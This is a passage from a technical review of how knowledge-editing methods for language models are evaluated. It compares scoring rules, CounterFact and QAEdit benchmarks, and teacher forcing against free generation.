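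Contradictory records cause no problem when each edit goes into a fresh model, but in a batch, one model would have to state both that Michael Jordan plays baseball and that he plays soccer. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues therefore created Multi-CounterFact (MCF) by removing records that give the same subject and relation different targets. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports that MCF has 20,877 records, so the filter removed about 5% of the original dataset.

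The filter removes only direct contradictions between edits. It allows one edit to move Gazi University out of Ankara and another to move TRT Avaz, a Turkish broadcaster, out of the city too. But TRT Avaz appears in a neighbourhood prompt for Gazi University, with "Ankara" as the answer that should not change. If both edits succeed, the change to TRT Avaz is counted as damage done by the Gazi University edit. This can happen more often in larger batches.

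The random ranking described above also occurred in practice on MCF. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, ROME scored 50.2% for efficacy, 50.4% for generalization and 50.2% for specificity. Its S of 50.3 was more than double the unedited model's 22.4, but its consistency score fell from 29.4 to 3.3. A form of fine-tuning reached an S of 67.6 with a fluency score of 293.9, and Meng and colleagues describe its text generation as a complete failure. S can therefore be badly misleading without the text scores. MEMIT had the best S, at 85.8, and kept both fluency (619.9) and consistency (40.1) high.

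Researchers have kept using MCF to test large batches of edits. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested between 1 and 10,000 edits on GPT-J and LLaMA (7B), using both MCF and zsRE.

### What false facts cannot show

CounterFact tests whether an editor can replace a true answer with a false one, whereas most people who want to edit a model want to correct a mistake or update a fact. It is hard to say which task is more difficult. Inserting a false answer means overriding whatever the model learned about the true one. But a real correction may concern an obscure subject, or an answer that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as the name of a new head of government. CounterFact has no answers that new, because it takes all its targets from existing ParaRel entries. The answers are also short, and *EVEDIT*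 (2024) points out that the evaluation covers only the generation of single words.

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues also inserted some true facts into GPT-J. For the results of the 2022 elections in the United States, they measured an efficacy of 100% and a generalization of 94%. In a second test, they inserted the constellations of 289 stars, and the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%. The 86% isn't directly comparable to the 98.9% efficacy that MEMIT achieved with 10,000 false facts, because accuracy normally means that the model's top answer is correct, while efficacy on CounterFact only requires the model to rank the target above one other answer. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether real facts are harder to insert. Later tests on real errors address that question more directly.

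A false fact also leaves it unclear what else should change. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian. His gender should clearly stay the same, but if the model then gives Canada as his birthplace, it might be drawing a reasonable conclusion, or the edit might have damaged another fact. One could look up the birthplace if the change of citizenship were real, but not when it is invented, so the paper uses GPT-4 to filter such doubtful cases out of its specificity test.

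The generated texts have the same problem. After ROME edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model writes that the tower is across from St. Peter's Basilica. This statement fits the edit and suggests that the new fact affects more than the original prompt, but nobody can check whether the statement is correct.

One remedy is to give a reason for the change. *EVEDIT* rewrites CounterFact's bare statements as events, such as the violinist Toko Yasuda discovering a passion for the piano in 2024. This makes it clearer which older facts still hold. About 7,000 of the original records were lost in the conversion, so the new test covers a narrower set of edits.

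Another option is to use real changes. Orange's *A dataset designed as a resource to perform atomic factual knowledge updates* presents WikiFactDiff, which collects facts that changed between two chosen dates, along with neighbouring facts to check for side effects. But real changes bring back the problem CounterFact was meant to solve, because a model trained after the change may already give the new answer, and the tester has to measure that first. The risk is much smaller with invented facts, which helps explain why CounterFact remains in use. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) describes it as more challenging than zsRE and uses its fluency and consistency tests.

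## Four ways to score the same answer

Papers that use zsRE and papers that use CounterFact both report a score called efficacy, but they calculate it differently. CounterFact scores compare the probabilities of the target and original answers, while zsRE scores give credit for each matching token. Some newer datasets score text that the model generates on its own. The same edit can pass under one rule and fail under another, and the choice of rule can change which editor ranks first.

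### The formulas

Let q be the edit prompt, o the original answer, and y the target answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ. Let g be the text that the model generates freely after q. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each formula gives the score for one record, and efficacy is the average over all records.

| Scoring rule | Score for one record | Where it is customary |
|---|---|---|
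| Probability comparison | 1[P(y given q) > P(o given q)] | CounterFact |
| Most probable answer | 1[y = the answer a with the highest P(a given q)] | Formulas in papers that use zsRE |
| Token match ratio | (1/n) Σ 1[yᵢ = the token v with the highest P(v given q, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)] | Reported zsRE scores |
| Exact match | 1[g = y] | MQuAKE and RippleEdits, in a looser form |

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, describe which scoring rule each dataset uses. MQuAKE tests whether a model can combine an edited fact with other facts. For example, after an edit that makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. RippleEdits tests other consequences of an edit and checks whether the model has lost earlier knowledge. Both datasets list several accepted forms of each answer,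 and the tester counts a success if any of them appears anywhere in a fixed number of generated tokens. This string match is a looser rule because the generated text g may contain much more than the answer.

Released code helps spread these conventions. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an editor for long sequences of edits, runs the earlier editors with the code for AlphaEdit and RLEdit. It also follows earlier papers in using a different scoring rule for each of the two main datasets.

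### A worked example

In this fictional example, an edit should change the answer to "Where does Watts Humphrey work?" from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", and each word counts as one token. After the edit, the model gives "Harvard" a probability of 0.40 as the first token, "Massachusetts" 0.10 and "Illinois" 0.05. After "Massachusetts", it gives each of the three remaining words a probability of 0.99, and after "Harvard", it gives "University" 0.95.

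- Probability comparison gives 1. The target has a probability of 0.10 × 0.99³, or about 0.097. The original answer can't exceed 0.05, the probability of its first token.
- The token match ratio is 0.75. The top prediction at the first position is "Harvard", which is wrong. The tester then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model gets the other three tokens right.
- The most probable answer gives 0, because "Harvard University" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38.
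- Exact match gives 0, because a model that takes the most probable token at each step writes "Harvard University".

If every record in a dataset were like this, efficacy would be 100%, 75% or 0%, depending on the rule, but a user who asked any of the questions would get the wrong answer.

The 0.75 may not reflect any effect of the edit, since an unedited model that answered "Illinois Institute of Technology" would very likely have had the same score. Probability comparison does show that the edit changed which of the two answers was more probable. It can also be the stricter rule. If the edit had raised "Massachusetts" only to 0.04, with "Illinois" still at 0.05 and its remaining words near certain, probability comparison would give 0 and the token match ratio would still be 0.75.

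A perfect token match ratio is much stronger evidence. If the model's top prediction is right at every position under teacher forcing, the model will also produce the target when it generates freely, choosing its top token at each step. It chooses the correct first token, so it sees the same text at the second step as under teacher forcing, and the same holds at every later step. Giving credit only for a complete match would therefore produce the same result as free generation on those n tokens.

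Finding the most probable answer is hard because the tester would have to compare every possible answer. Taking the top token at each step is a practical substitute, but it can give a different result. If the 0.40 probability of "Harvard" were split evenly among ten continuations, each answer would have a probability of 0.04. "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" could then be the most probable complete answer, even though the generated text would still start with "Harvard".

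Comparing probabilities puts longer answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A two-token target with a probability of 0.3 at each step has a total probability of 0.09, which is lower than that of a one-token original with a probability of 0.10. Pohl and colleagues compare the likelihoods of the whole answers. Wang and colleagues state that CounterFact scoring drops surplus tokens until both answers have the same length, although the formula they print doesn't include this step. If the original answer is "Harvard", only the word "Massachusetts" would count towards the target's score. Wang and colleagues warn that this can make the evaluation of long targets inaccurate.

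### How the ranking of editors changes

Pohl and colleagues applied three of the rules to the same edited models: probability comparison, the token match ratio, and a string match in the first 20 generated tokens. Only CounterFact consistently supplies the two competing answers that probability comparison needs, so they scored the other datasets with only the other two rules. They used 2,048 records each from zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, and made the edits in batches of 16 on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

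They compared MEMIT with three other editors. LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. The in-context editor leaves the model alone and puts the new facts in front of each prompt. The context retriever does the same, but only with the four facts closest to the prompt. These are the percentages for GPT-J:

| Editor | zsRE: token match | zsRE: string match | CounterFact: probability comparison | CounterFact: token match | CounterFact: string match |
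|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited GPT-J) | 27.8 | 6.6 | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| MEMIT | 72.7 | 62.9 | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| LoRA | 75.6 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| In-context editor | 76.4 | 65.6 | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| Context retriever | 73.5 | 61.9 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 50.5 |

On CounterFact, MEMIT ranks first on probability comparison, third on string match and last on token match. Its ranks are the same on GPT-2 XL. Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT is the worst editor on both string match and token match, but in their tables LoRA has the lowest string match. They conclude that probability comparison on CounterFact appears to favour MEMIT.

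This finding may reflect more than efficacy. Under probability comparison, the unedited GPT-J scores 61.4% in the table, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 16.2% for the same model on the edit prompts and 83.1% on the neighbourhood prompts. The table's scores therefore probably combine all the prompts in a record, most of which are neighbourhood prompts. If so, MEMIT's lead may come more from leaving neighbouring facts intact than from successful edits.

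On RippleEdits, the scoring rule determines whether editing seems to help. All four editors beat the unedited GPT-J's 35.3% with token matching but fall below its 54.3% with string matching. The same pattern holds on GPT-2 XL. One reason the unedited models score so high is that RippleEdits tests for forgetting with questions they already answer correctly.

The ranking also reversed on MQuAKE. On GPT-J, the in-context editor beat the context retriever on token match (34.5% to 33.0%) but lost on string match (19.8% to 21.3%). MEMIT barely beat the unedited model on token match (21.1% to 20.4%) but scored about three times as high on string match (15.3% to 5.0%).

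Pohl and colleagues also tested batches of 1, 16, 64, 512 and 2,048 edits. With small batches, the in-context editor and the context retriever did better than MEMIT on MQuAKE and RippleEdits. Beyond 64 edits, the in-context editor's scores dropped sharply on zsRE and CounterFact, because the new facts exceeded the amount of text the model can process at once. MEMIT kept more of its performance as batches grew. A ranking therefore holds only for a particular batch size and scoring rule.

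A model can score well on edits and still be badly damaged, as the results for LoRA show. Pohl and colleagues had tuned LoRA's settings for batches of 16, and at that size it came second on zsRE under both rules. But when they used it to edit GPT-J with any batch larger than one, the model's perplexity on the word-prediction test LAMBADA rose into the millions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a value this high means the model had largely lost the ability to do the task.

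These experiments cover only four editors and two small, old models. Wang and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, in which they made 8,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, one after another. They scored the edits first by probability comparison and then by top-1 accuracy, the measure they use for zsRE. These are the efficacy percentages:

| Editor | Probability comparison | Top-1 accuracy |
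|---|---|---|
| None (unedited Llama-3-8B) | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.2 | 0.3 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 |

AlphaEdit has the highest score under probability comparison but scores well below RLEdit and HiEdit on top-1 accuracy. Fine-tuning scores almost the same as HiEdit under probability comparison, but its top-1 accuracy is lower than the unedited model's. Fine-tuning's 65.2% under probability comparison therefore clearly doesn't mean that the model gives the new answer in 65.2% of cases.

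Wang and colleagues benefit from the stricter rule, because it ranks their own editor first. Top-1 accuracy can also be too strict on CounterFact, where some prompts have many reasonable continuations. On the neighbourhood prompts, the unedited Llama-3-8B assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the false one in 89.8% of cases, but its top-1 accuracy is only 21.7%. But this strictness can't explain the differences between editors, because all were tested on the same prompts.

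### Checking string matches by hand

A string match can miss the answer if the model generates too little text, and it may find the right words by accident if the model generates too much. To measure these errors, Pohl and colleagues generated 64 tokens per prompt and had people judge whether the first answer was correct in 200 examples from GPT-J. They then compared these judgments with the string match.

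The sample of 200 was deliberately weighted toward difficult examples. In 150 of them, at least one editor first matched the expected answer in the second half of the text. The other 50 came from the remaining examples, in which the editors either gave the expected answer early or never gave it.

Missed correct answers were rare once the model had generated at least 10 tokens. False matches were the larger problem, and they became more common beyond about 30 tokens. For example, given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the model wrote about his time in the Italian Parliament and later added that he was born in Rome. String matching counted "Rome" as a correct answer, although the model had given it as his birthplace.

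In another case, the scorer reached a reasonable verdict for the wrong reason. Asked about the main mineral in lithium batteries, the model began its answer with "Lithium". The scorer missed this word because the match was case-sensitive and the expected answer had a lowercase "l". It counted the answer as correct only because "lithium salts" appeared later.

False matches can also affect the ranking of editors. On GPT-J, the context retriever gained on the in-context editor as the generated text got longer, and Pohl and colleagues attribute this mainly to a higher rate of false matches.

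With 24 generated tokens, the string match agreed with the raters in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the better of two LLM judges did at least as well. The error rate is probably lower in an ordinary sample, because three quarters of this sample were late matches. Pohl and colleagues still consider string matching perhaps the most valid of the three rules, since people use language models to generate text. Their results support keeping the generated text short, at least for questions with short answers.

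### Formulas and names in 2026 papers

The formula in a paper doesn't always match the scores it reports. *MetaKE* defines zsRE efficacy as the share of edits for which the target is the model's most probable answer. Wang and colleagues give the same formula, but their text describes the score as the top-1 accuracy of all tokens in the target, which suggests a token match ratio.

A model's score before editing helps identify which scoring rule a paper used. In Pohl and colleagues' zsRE tests, the unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% on token match and 6.6% on string match, and the unedited GPT-2 XL scored 23.9% and 4.9%. Fang and colleagues report a baseline of 26.3% for GPT-J, and Meng and colleagues report 22.2% for GPT-2 XL. Both baselines are close to the token match scores and far above the string match scores, so both papers very probably give partial credit. *MetaKE* uses Fang and colleagues'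 test protocol, so its zsRE efficacy of 96.8% on Llama-3 (8B) is probably also a token match ratio, and the share of completely correct answers may be lower.

The specificity formula in *MetaKE* has a similar problem. It compares the edited model's answers to unrelated zsRE questions with the model's own answers before the edit. An unedited model would score 100% on this measure, but *MetaKE* reports only 33.1% for its own editor on Llama-3 (8B). If the researchers used the formula as written, the editor changed about two thirds of the unrelated answers. More likely, they compared the answers with the dataset's reference answers, since the unedited model scores 31.9% on that test.

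Some papers report more than one measure for the same edits. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to OLMo-2-Instruct. For their baseline set-up, they report an "ES" of 96.1% and a "PS" of 83.1%, the usual abbreviations for CounterFact's success scores on edit prompts and paraphrases, along with an "Effi" of 83.0% and a "Gen" of 44.3%. The second pair probably requires the target to be the top prediction. If so, the edited model gives the target a higher probability than the original answer on most paraphrases, but would produce it as its answer on fewer than half of them.

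The names of the three properties also vary. In *MuEdit*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) edit one model for several kinds of task in turn and report "Specificity, Generalization, and Locality" for zsRE. "Specificity" is elsewhere a synonym for locality, but here it replaces "efficacy" and almost certainly means whether the edits succeeded.

This can mislead a reader who looks only at the tables. Liang and colleagues report that a better order of tasks raised AlphaEdit's zsRE "specificity" from 30.1% to 55.1%. This most likely means that more of the edits worked, whereas higher specificity in the usual sense would mean that the edits did less damage to other knowledge. Likewise, their method's "specificity" of 88.5% on Llama-3 (8B) corresponds to the 96.8% efficacy in *MetaKE*, not to its 33.1% specificity. Even the two efficacy scores aren't directly comparable, because Liang and colleagues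 measured theirs after editing the same model for four other tasks.

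## Teacher forcing against free generation

Teacher forcing gives a model the correct earlier tokens and the length of the correct answer, which no user could provide. To measure how much this help raises scores, Yang and colleagues scored the same single edits in the customary way and in a way closer to ordinary use. Average efficacy fell from about 96% in the customary test to between 39% and 56% in the other, depending on the dataset. They then changed one part of the test at a time to see how each affected the scores.

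### Questions, editors and models

A low score on a new test could come from harder questions or from stricter scoring. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to zsRE, CounterFact and a new dataset, QAEdit.

QAEdit has 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets: 3,610 Google queries from Natural Questions, 11,313 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, which OpenAI compiled. These datasets lack the parts of an edit record other than the question and answer, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify the subject of each question and write the rephrasing. They checked some of the rephrasings by hand and drew the unrelated questions at random from those in zsRE. Art and culture account for 27% of the questions and history and politics for 21%, and they defend this distribution as a reflection of what people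 ask about.

The experiments covered FT-M, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. MEND doesn't work with Llama-3-8b's architecture, which leaves 17 combinations of editor and model. The ROME tests used a corrected version, because the original code computes its keys inconsistently. Every edit went into a fresh copy of the model. The test data were 10,000 records each from zsRE and CounterFact, plus the QAEdit questions that the model had answered wrongly before editing.

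### The two protocols

Yang and colleagues call the customary protocol "synthetic" and their own WILD, for "Without Intervention, Live Decoding".

| Part of the test | Customary protocol | Realistic protocol (WILD) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question after the instruction "Please answer the question" |
| Decoding | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Cut-off | The length of the target answer | A full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker |
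| Scoring | Token match ratio | An LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini), or exact match as a cheaper option |

In one of their examples, the question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the target answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Under teacher forcing, the model's five predictions are "Beyoncé", "Jean", "is", "Toby" and "Gad". Three of them match, so the score is 60%. When the same model generates freely, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and stops, and the judge gives it zero.

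Yang and colleagues traced teacher forcing, the customary protocol, to the code released with ROME and with IKE, an editor that works through examples in the prompt, and found that it had spread from there to later papers. The EasyEdit toolkit also used teacher forcing at the time of their research in February 2025, but it now also offers free generation.

Researchers also use teacher forcing because it takes less computation. Liu and colleagues explain that it predicts all the answer tokens in a single pass through the model, whereas free generation needs a new pass for each token. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, also attribute earlier papers' use of teacher forcing to the computation it saves.

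### Results for single edits

The table shows efficacy in percent, first under the usual protocol and then under the realistic one. Each figure is an editor's average over the models it was tested on, calculated from the published results.

| Editor | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 57.0 | 100.0 → 83.9 | 100.0 → 57.8 |
| MEND | 97.2 → 50.4 | 90.9 → 45.5 | 92.3 → 43.9 |
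| ROME | 90.6 → 72.3 | 98.7 → 86.0 | 92.9 → 61.0 |
| MEMIT | 93.3 → 73.2 | 98.6 → 85.5 | 91.5 → 58.8 |
| GRACE | 99.3 → 3.5 | 99.9 → 1.1 | 99.1 → 1.6 |
| WISE | 93.5 → 8.8 | 89.1 → 28.7 | 96.2 → 12.0 |
| All 17 combinations | 95.6 → 43.8 | 96.5 → 55.7 | 95.6 → 38.9 |

Harder questions explain little of the drop in scores. Under the customary protocol, the averages for the three datasets are within a point of each other, and under the realistic protocol zsRE is only five points above QAEdit. Switching from the customary to the realistic protocol lowers the average by at least 40 points on every dataset. The often-quoted drop from 96.8% to 38.5% is for one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, on QAEdit.

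GRACE and WISE, the two editors that add a memory to the model, lower the average considerably. Without them, average efficacy under the realistic protocol would be 64% on zsRE, 78% on CounterFact and 56% on QAEdit. The other four editors therefore succeed more than half the time on average, but this is still far below the 94% to 98% they reach under the customary protocol.

Yang and colleagues write that GRACE and WISE both fall below 5%. Their table supports this for GRACE's efficacy, which never exceeds 3.6%. But WISE falls below 5% in only two of nine cases, both with Mistral-7b, and reaches 52.1% on CounterFact with Llama-2-7b-chat.

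The protocol also changes the ranking. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, GRACE falls from second place (99.9%) to last (1.8%), and FT-M falls from first to third, behind ROME and MEMIT.

Average generalization also falls, from 79.2% to 40.0% on zsRE, from 40.5% to 28.3% on CounterFact and from 77.9% to 35.1% on QAEdit. On CounterFact, however, ROME and MEMIT score higher under the realistic protocol with both Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. ROME rises from 42.2% to 49.1% on Llama-3-8b. The realistic protocol is therefore not stricter in every respect, since an instruction may help the model recognize a question and a judge can accept an answer in different words.

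Oddly, models edited with GRACE also answer a larger share of QAEdit's rephrased questions correctly (8.0% to 10.3%) than of the questions used for the edits (at most 1.8%). The edits can hardly be the cause. The unedited models failed every question in its original wording, but they can probably answer some of them when reworded. If so, the baseline for generalization on QAEdit is above zero, even though the researchers selected the records to make the baseline for efficacy zero.

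### Changing one part at a time

The comparison so far changes all four parts of the test at once, so Yang and colleagues ran a controlled study to separate their effects, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 records from QAEdit. Each cell in this table gives two efficacy percentages, the first for the question alone and the second for the question preceded by the instruction.

| Editor | Teacher forcing, token match ratio | Free generation, cut at the target's length, token match ratio | The same text, LLM judge | Free generation until the model stops, LLM judge |
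|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 / 93.7 | 100.0 / 80.0 | 100.0 / 75.1 | 20.2 / 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 / 93.0 | 96.7 / 85.1 | 95.4 / 78.3 | 47.8 / 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 / 90.7 | 92.9 / 78.6 | 88.6 / 70.4 | 46.1 / 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 / 41.2 | 99.6 / 3.6 | 99.2 / 0.3 | 30.1 / 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 / 83.8 | 76.5 / 59.2 | 70.0 / 48.2 | 4.6 / 10.8 |

When the prompt contains only the question, ROME scores 98.5% under teacher forcing and 96.7% when the model generates from its own tokens. Replacing the token match ratio with a judge lowers the score to 95.4%. All three scores count only as many tokens as the target answer has. When the model generates until it stops on its own, the score falls to 47.8%.

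Adding the instruction lowers ROME's teacher-forced score from 98.5% to 93.0%. The score then falls to 85.1% with free generation, to 78.3% with the judge (78.9% in another of the paper's tables), and to 55.6% with natural stopping. Replacing the cut-off with natural stopping accounts for 23 of the 43 points lost.

The final score is higher with the instruction than without it, although every earlier score is lower. Yang and colleagues explain that the instruction helps the model end its answer. The effect is even larger for FT-M, which scores 52.8% with the instruction and 20.2% without it.

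### How errors propagate

In free generation, one wrong token can lead to others, which teacher forcing prevents. A simple calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose that a model predicts each token correctly with probability p as long as all the earlier tokens are correct, and that no token matches after the first mistake. For an answer of n tokens, the expected scores are:

- p for the token match ratio under teacher forcing
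- (p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n for the token match ratio in free generation
- pⁿ for a completely correct answer in free generation

For a four-token answer, the formulas convert ROME's 98.5% with the bare question into a token match ratio of 96.3%, with 94.1% of answers completely correct. The measured scores are 96.7% on token match and 95.4% according to the judge. With the instruction, ROME's 93.0% converts to 83.7% and 74.8%, and the measured scores are 85.1% and 78.3%. The assumptions behind the formulas are crude, but all four estimates are within 3.5 percentage points of the measured scores.

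Feeding the model the correct earlier tokens makes little difference when nearly all its predictions are right, because there are few errors to propagate. It matters more as accuracy drops and answers get longer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), a paper on whether edits really replace what a model knew, notes that the targets in most editing datasets have fewer than five tokens. The same study with longer targets would probably show a larger effect of teacher forcing.

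*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives error propagation as one reason editors that do well under teacher forcing often do badly in free generation after aggressive weight changes. After such changes, a model may be able to predict the next token of a correct answer but not generate the whole answer on its own.

### GRACE: a different cause

With the bare question, GRACE shows a more extreme version of ROME's pattern. Its score stays above 99% until the model has to stop generating by itself, then falls to 30.1%.

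Adding the instruction lowers the score to 41.2% even under teacher forcing, apparently because it moves the input's internal representation too far from the stored key, so the model answers as if it had not been edited. Free generation lowers the score further, to 3.6%. Almost all of the 41.2% must therefore come from tokens that the model could predict only because the tester had supplied the preceding ones.

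Under teacher forcing, a model on which the edit has almost no effect still gets about 40% of the tokens right, even though the test uses questions chosen because the unedited model answered them wrongly. This figure gives a rough baseline for teacher-forced scores.

The result also contradicts Yang and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the poor scores of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong information that the model adds after a correct answer. Their explanation fits WISE, whose score drops from 48.2% to 10.8% when the model has to stop by itself. It doesn't fit GRACE in the realistic protocol, where only 0.3% of answers are right even when everything past the target's length is removed.

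### The cut-off at the correct length

Yang and colleagues attribute inflated scores mainly to teacher forcing and the cut-off. In their controlled study, the cut-off usually inflates scores more. With the bare question, replacing the fed tokens with the model's own lowers the five editors' scores by 4 points on average, whereas letting the model stop by itself lowers them by 61.

With the instruction, the two averages are nearly equal, at 19 and 20 points, but GRACE distorts this comparison. The other four editors average 15 points for the fed tokens and 25 for the cut-off. The comparison is approximate because the study measured the first loss with the token match ratio and the second with a judge.

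Teacher forcing supplies both the target's tokens and its length. Testers who switch to free generation but still cut the text at the target's length remove only the help from the tokens, which for most of these editors is smaller than the help from the length.

FT-M is the clearest example. With the bare question, it scores 100% under every rule, including exact match, as long as the tester cuts the text, so the model begins every answer with exactly the right words. When the model has to stop by itself, the judge accepts only 20.2% of the answers. The errors in the other 79.8% must have come after the correct answer, unless the judge made a mistake.

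The paper prints three examples of what can follow:

- Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, the model gives the target answer, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and then repeats the name over and over.
- Asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, it starts with the target "Mary Kom" but continues with "is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics".
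- Asked "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", it starts with the target "April 1st" and continues with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

The usual protocol would give all three answers a full score, although these failures would trouble a user to different degrees. The first answer is tiresome but contains the right name. The second never answers the question, although its first two words match the target. The third is false, but the question is also confused, and it is hard to say what a good answer would be.

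### Why edited models don't stop

The usual editing code does not train the model to stop after the target answer. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a later paper by much the same group, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that earlier editing code leaves out the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text. Ordinary fine-tuning requires this token. Without it, the edit raises the probability of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but not the probability that the output ends there.

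In the later paper, they add the marker to the target answers for every editor they test, which may make a large difference. In the earlier paper, after 1,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8b, FT-M had an efficacy of 87.9% under teacher forcing but 1.3% in free generation. In the later one, it reached 75.3% in free generation after 1,000 such edits to the instruction-tuned version of the model. The different model version may explain some of the increase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marker. A direct test would repeat the single edits with and without it.

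If the marker does solve much of the problem, many of the failures in the controlled study come from an incomplete training target, which is easy to correct, and are weak evidence of whether the model learned the new fact. They are still failures for anyone who uses the edited model as it is. A tester can separate failures to learn the fact from failures to end the answer correctly by reporting two scores, one for the answer cut at the correct length and one for the answer as the model ends it.

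### What the controlled study leaves open

The cut-off test has no unedited model for comparison. Base models are trained only to continue text, so they often keep writing after answering a question, even without edits. Mistral-7b is a base model, and Llama-3-8b probably is too, judging by its name. Some of the loss that the study attributes to the edits may therefore have existed before them.

The available evidence suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Before any edit, Llama-3-8b answered 8,782 of the 19,249 QAEdit questions (46%) acceptably. If the researchers used the same stopping rule there, the model ended its answer in time in at least those cases. Llama-2-7b-chat, which was trained for conversation, also has no clear advantage after editing. Its average efficacy on QAEdit with FT-M, ROME and MEMIT is 58%, compared with 56% for Mistral-7b and 63% for Llama-3-8b. A proper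 control would compare the unedited model's scores with and without the cut-off on questions it can answer.

The size of the losses is also less certain than the tables suggest. The main experiment and the last column of the controlled study appear to use the same protocol, editor, model and dataset, but ROME scores 69.1% in one and 55.6% in the other, and MEMIT scores 64.9% and 52.9%. With 3,000 records, the margin of error is about two points, so chance can't explain the gap and some setting must have differed. The teacher-forced scores of the two experiments agree almost exactly, so the difference probably lies in how the free text was generated or judged.

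The stopping rule has its own faults. Read literally, a rule that ends the answer at the first full stop would reduce "J. K. Rowling" to "J". It can also be too lenient, because it ignores everything after the first sentence. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* describes an edited model that first gives an answer based on the new fact, then takes it back and answers from its original knowledge. If the retraction came in a new sentence, the realistic protocol would count the answer as correct.

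One short instruction is also a poor sample of real use, and Yang and colleagues expect that richer or deliberately difficult prompts would lower the scores further. Their results apply only to methods that change a model's weights or add a memory to it, because the study leaves out editors that supply the new facts in the prompt. They acknowledge that such editors may do better on question answering.

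### Can the judge be trusted?

The judge in these experiments is GPT-4o-mini, with instructions modelled on those for SimpleQA. It receives the question, the target answer and the generated answer, and outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". A correct answer must contain all the important information in the target and nothing that contradicts it.

Under the instructions, the judge must also reject an answer that repeats itself. Their examples of incorrect answers include "Malia and Sasha", given four times in a row, for a question about Barack Obama's children. The repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" therefore counts as wrong. Yang and colleagues don't break down the failures by type, so it is impossible to tell how much the scores would rise if the judge accepted repetition.

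Exact match provides a partial check on the judge. For answers cut at the target's length, the two give similar scores when the prompt includes the instruction, for instance 78.9% from the judge and 78.3% from exact match for ROME. When the prompt is the bare question, the judge gives higher scores, for instance 99.2% against 90.0% for GRACE.

In that last case, exact match is probably wrong. GRACE's token match ratio was 99.6%. If 10% of its answers contained a wrong token, those answers would still match 96% of their tokens on average, which would require them to be about 25 tokens long. More likely, correct answers failed exact match because of spacing or punctuation. However, this check covers only the shortened answers, and the judge's decisions matter most for the answers that run on.

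The human ratings that Pohl and colleagues collected suggest that a good judge is about as reliable as a string match on short answers. That is reliable enough to detect the large drops in this study, but not to separate ROME from MEMIT when their scores are three points apart.

A finer scale can make a judge more informative. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* uses DeepSeek V4 Flash to give two scores from 0 to 5. The judge must write a short rationale before scoring and choose the lower score when in doubt, and the researchers compare its scores with human ratings. One answer received 3 for factuality because it completes the first of two reasoning steps and then digresses. Another, which takes back the new fact, received 0. A judge limited to "correct" and "incorrect" would very likely mark both answers incorrect.

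### Replies and later use

The later papers mostly accept the criticism of teacher forcing. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the use of correct answers at test time "potential data leakage" and evaluates all its editors with free generation.

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* comes closest to a reply. It agrees that teacher forcing inflates results but also criticizes the alternatives. Exact match can reject a correct answer because it uses a synonym or a different format. LLM judges are expensive and sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Both methods examine only the model's output, so neither can show whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model. This last objection also applies to teacher forcing, which looks only at the model's predictions. An edit must succeed in free generation to be useful, but that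 may not be enough.

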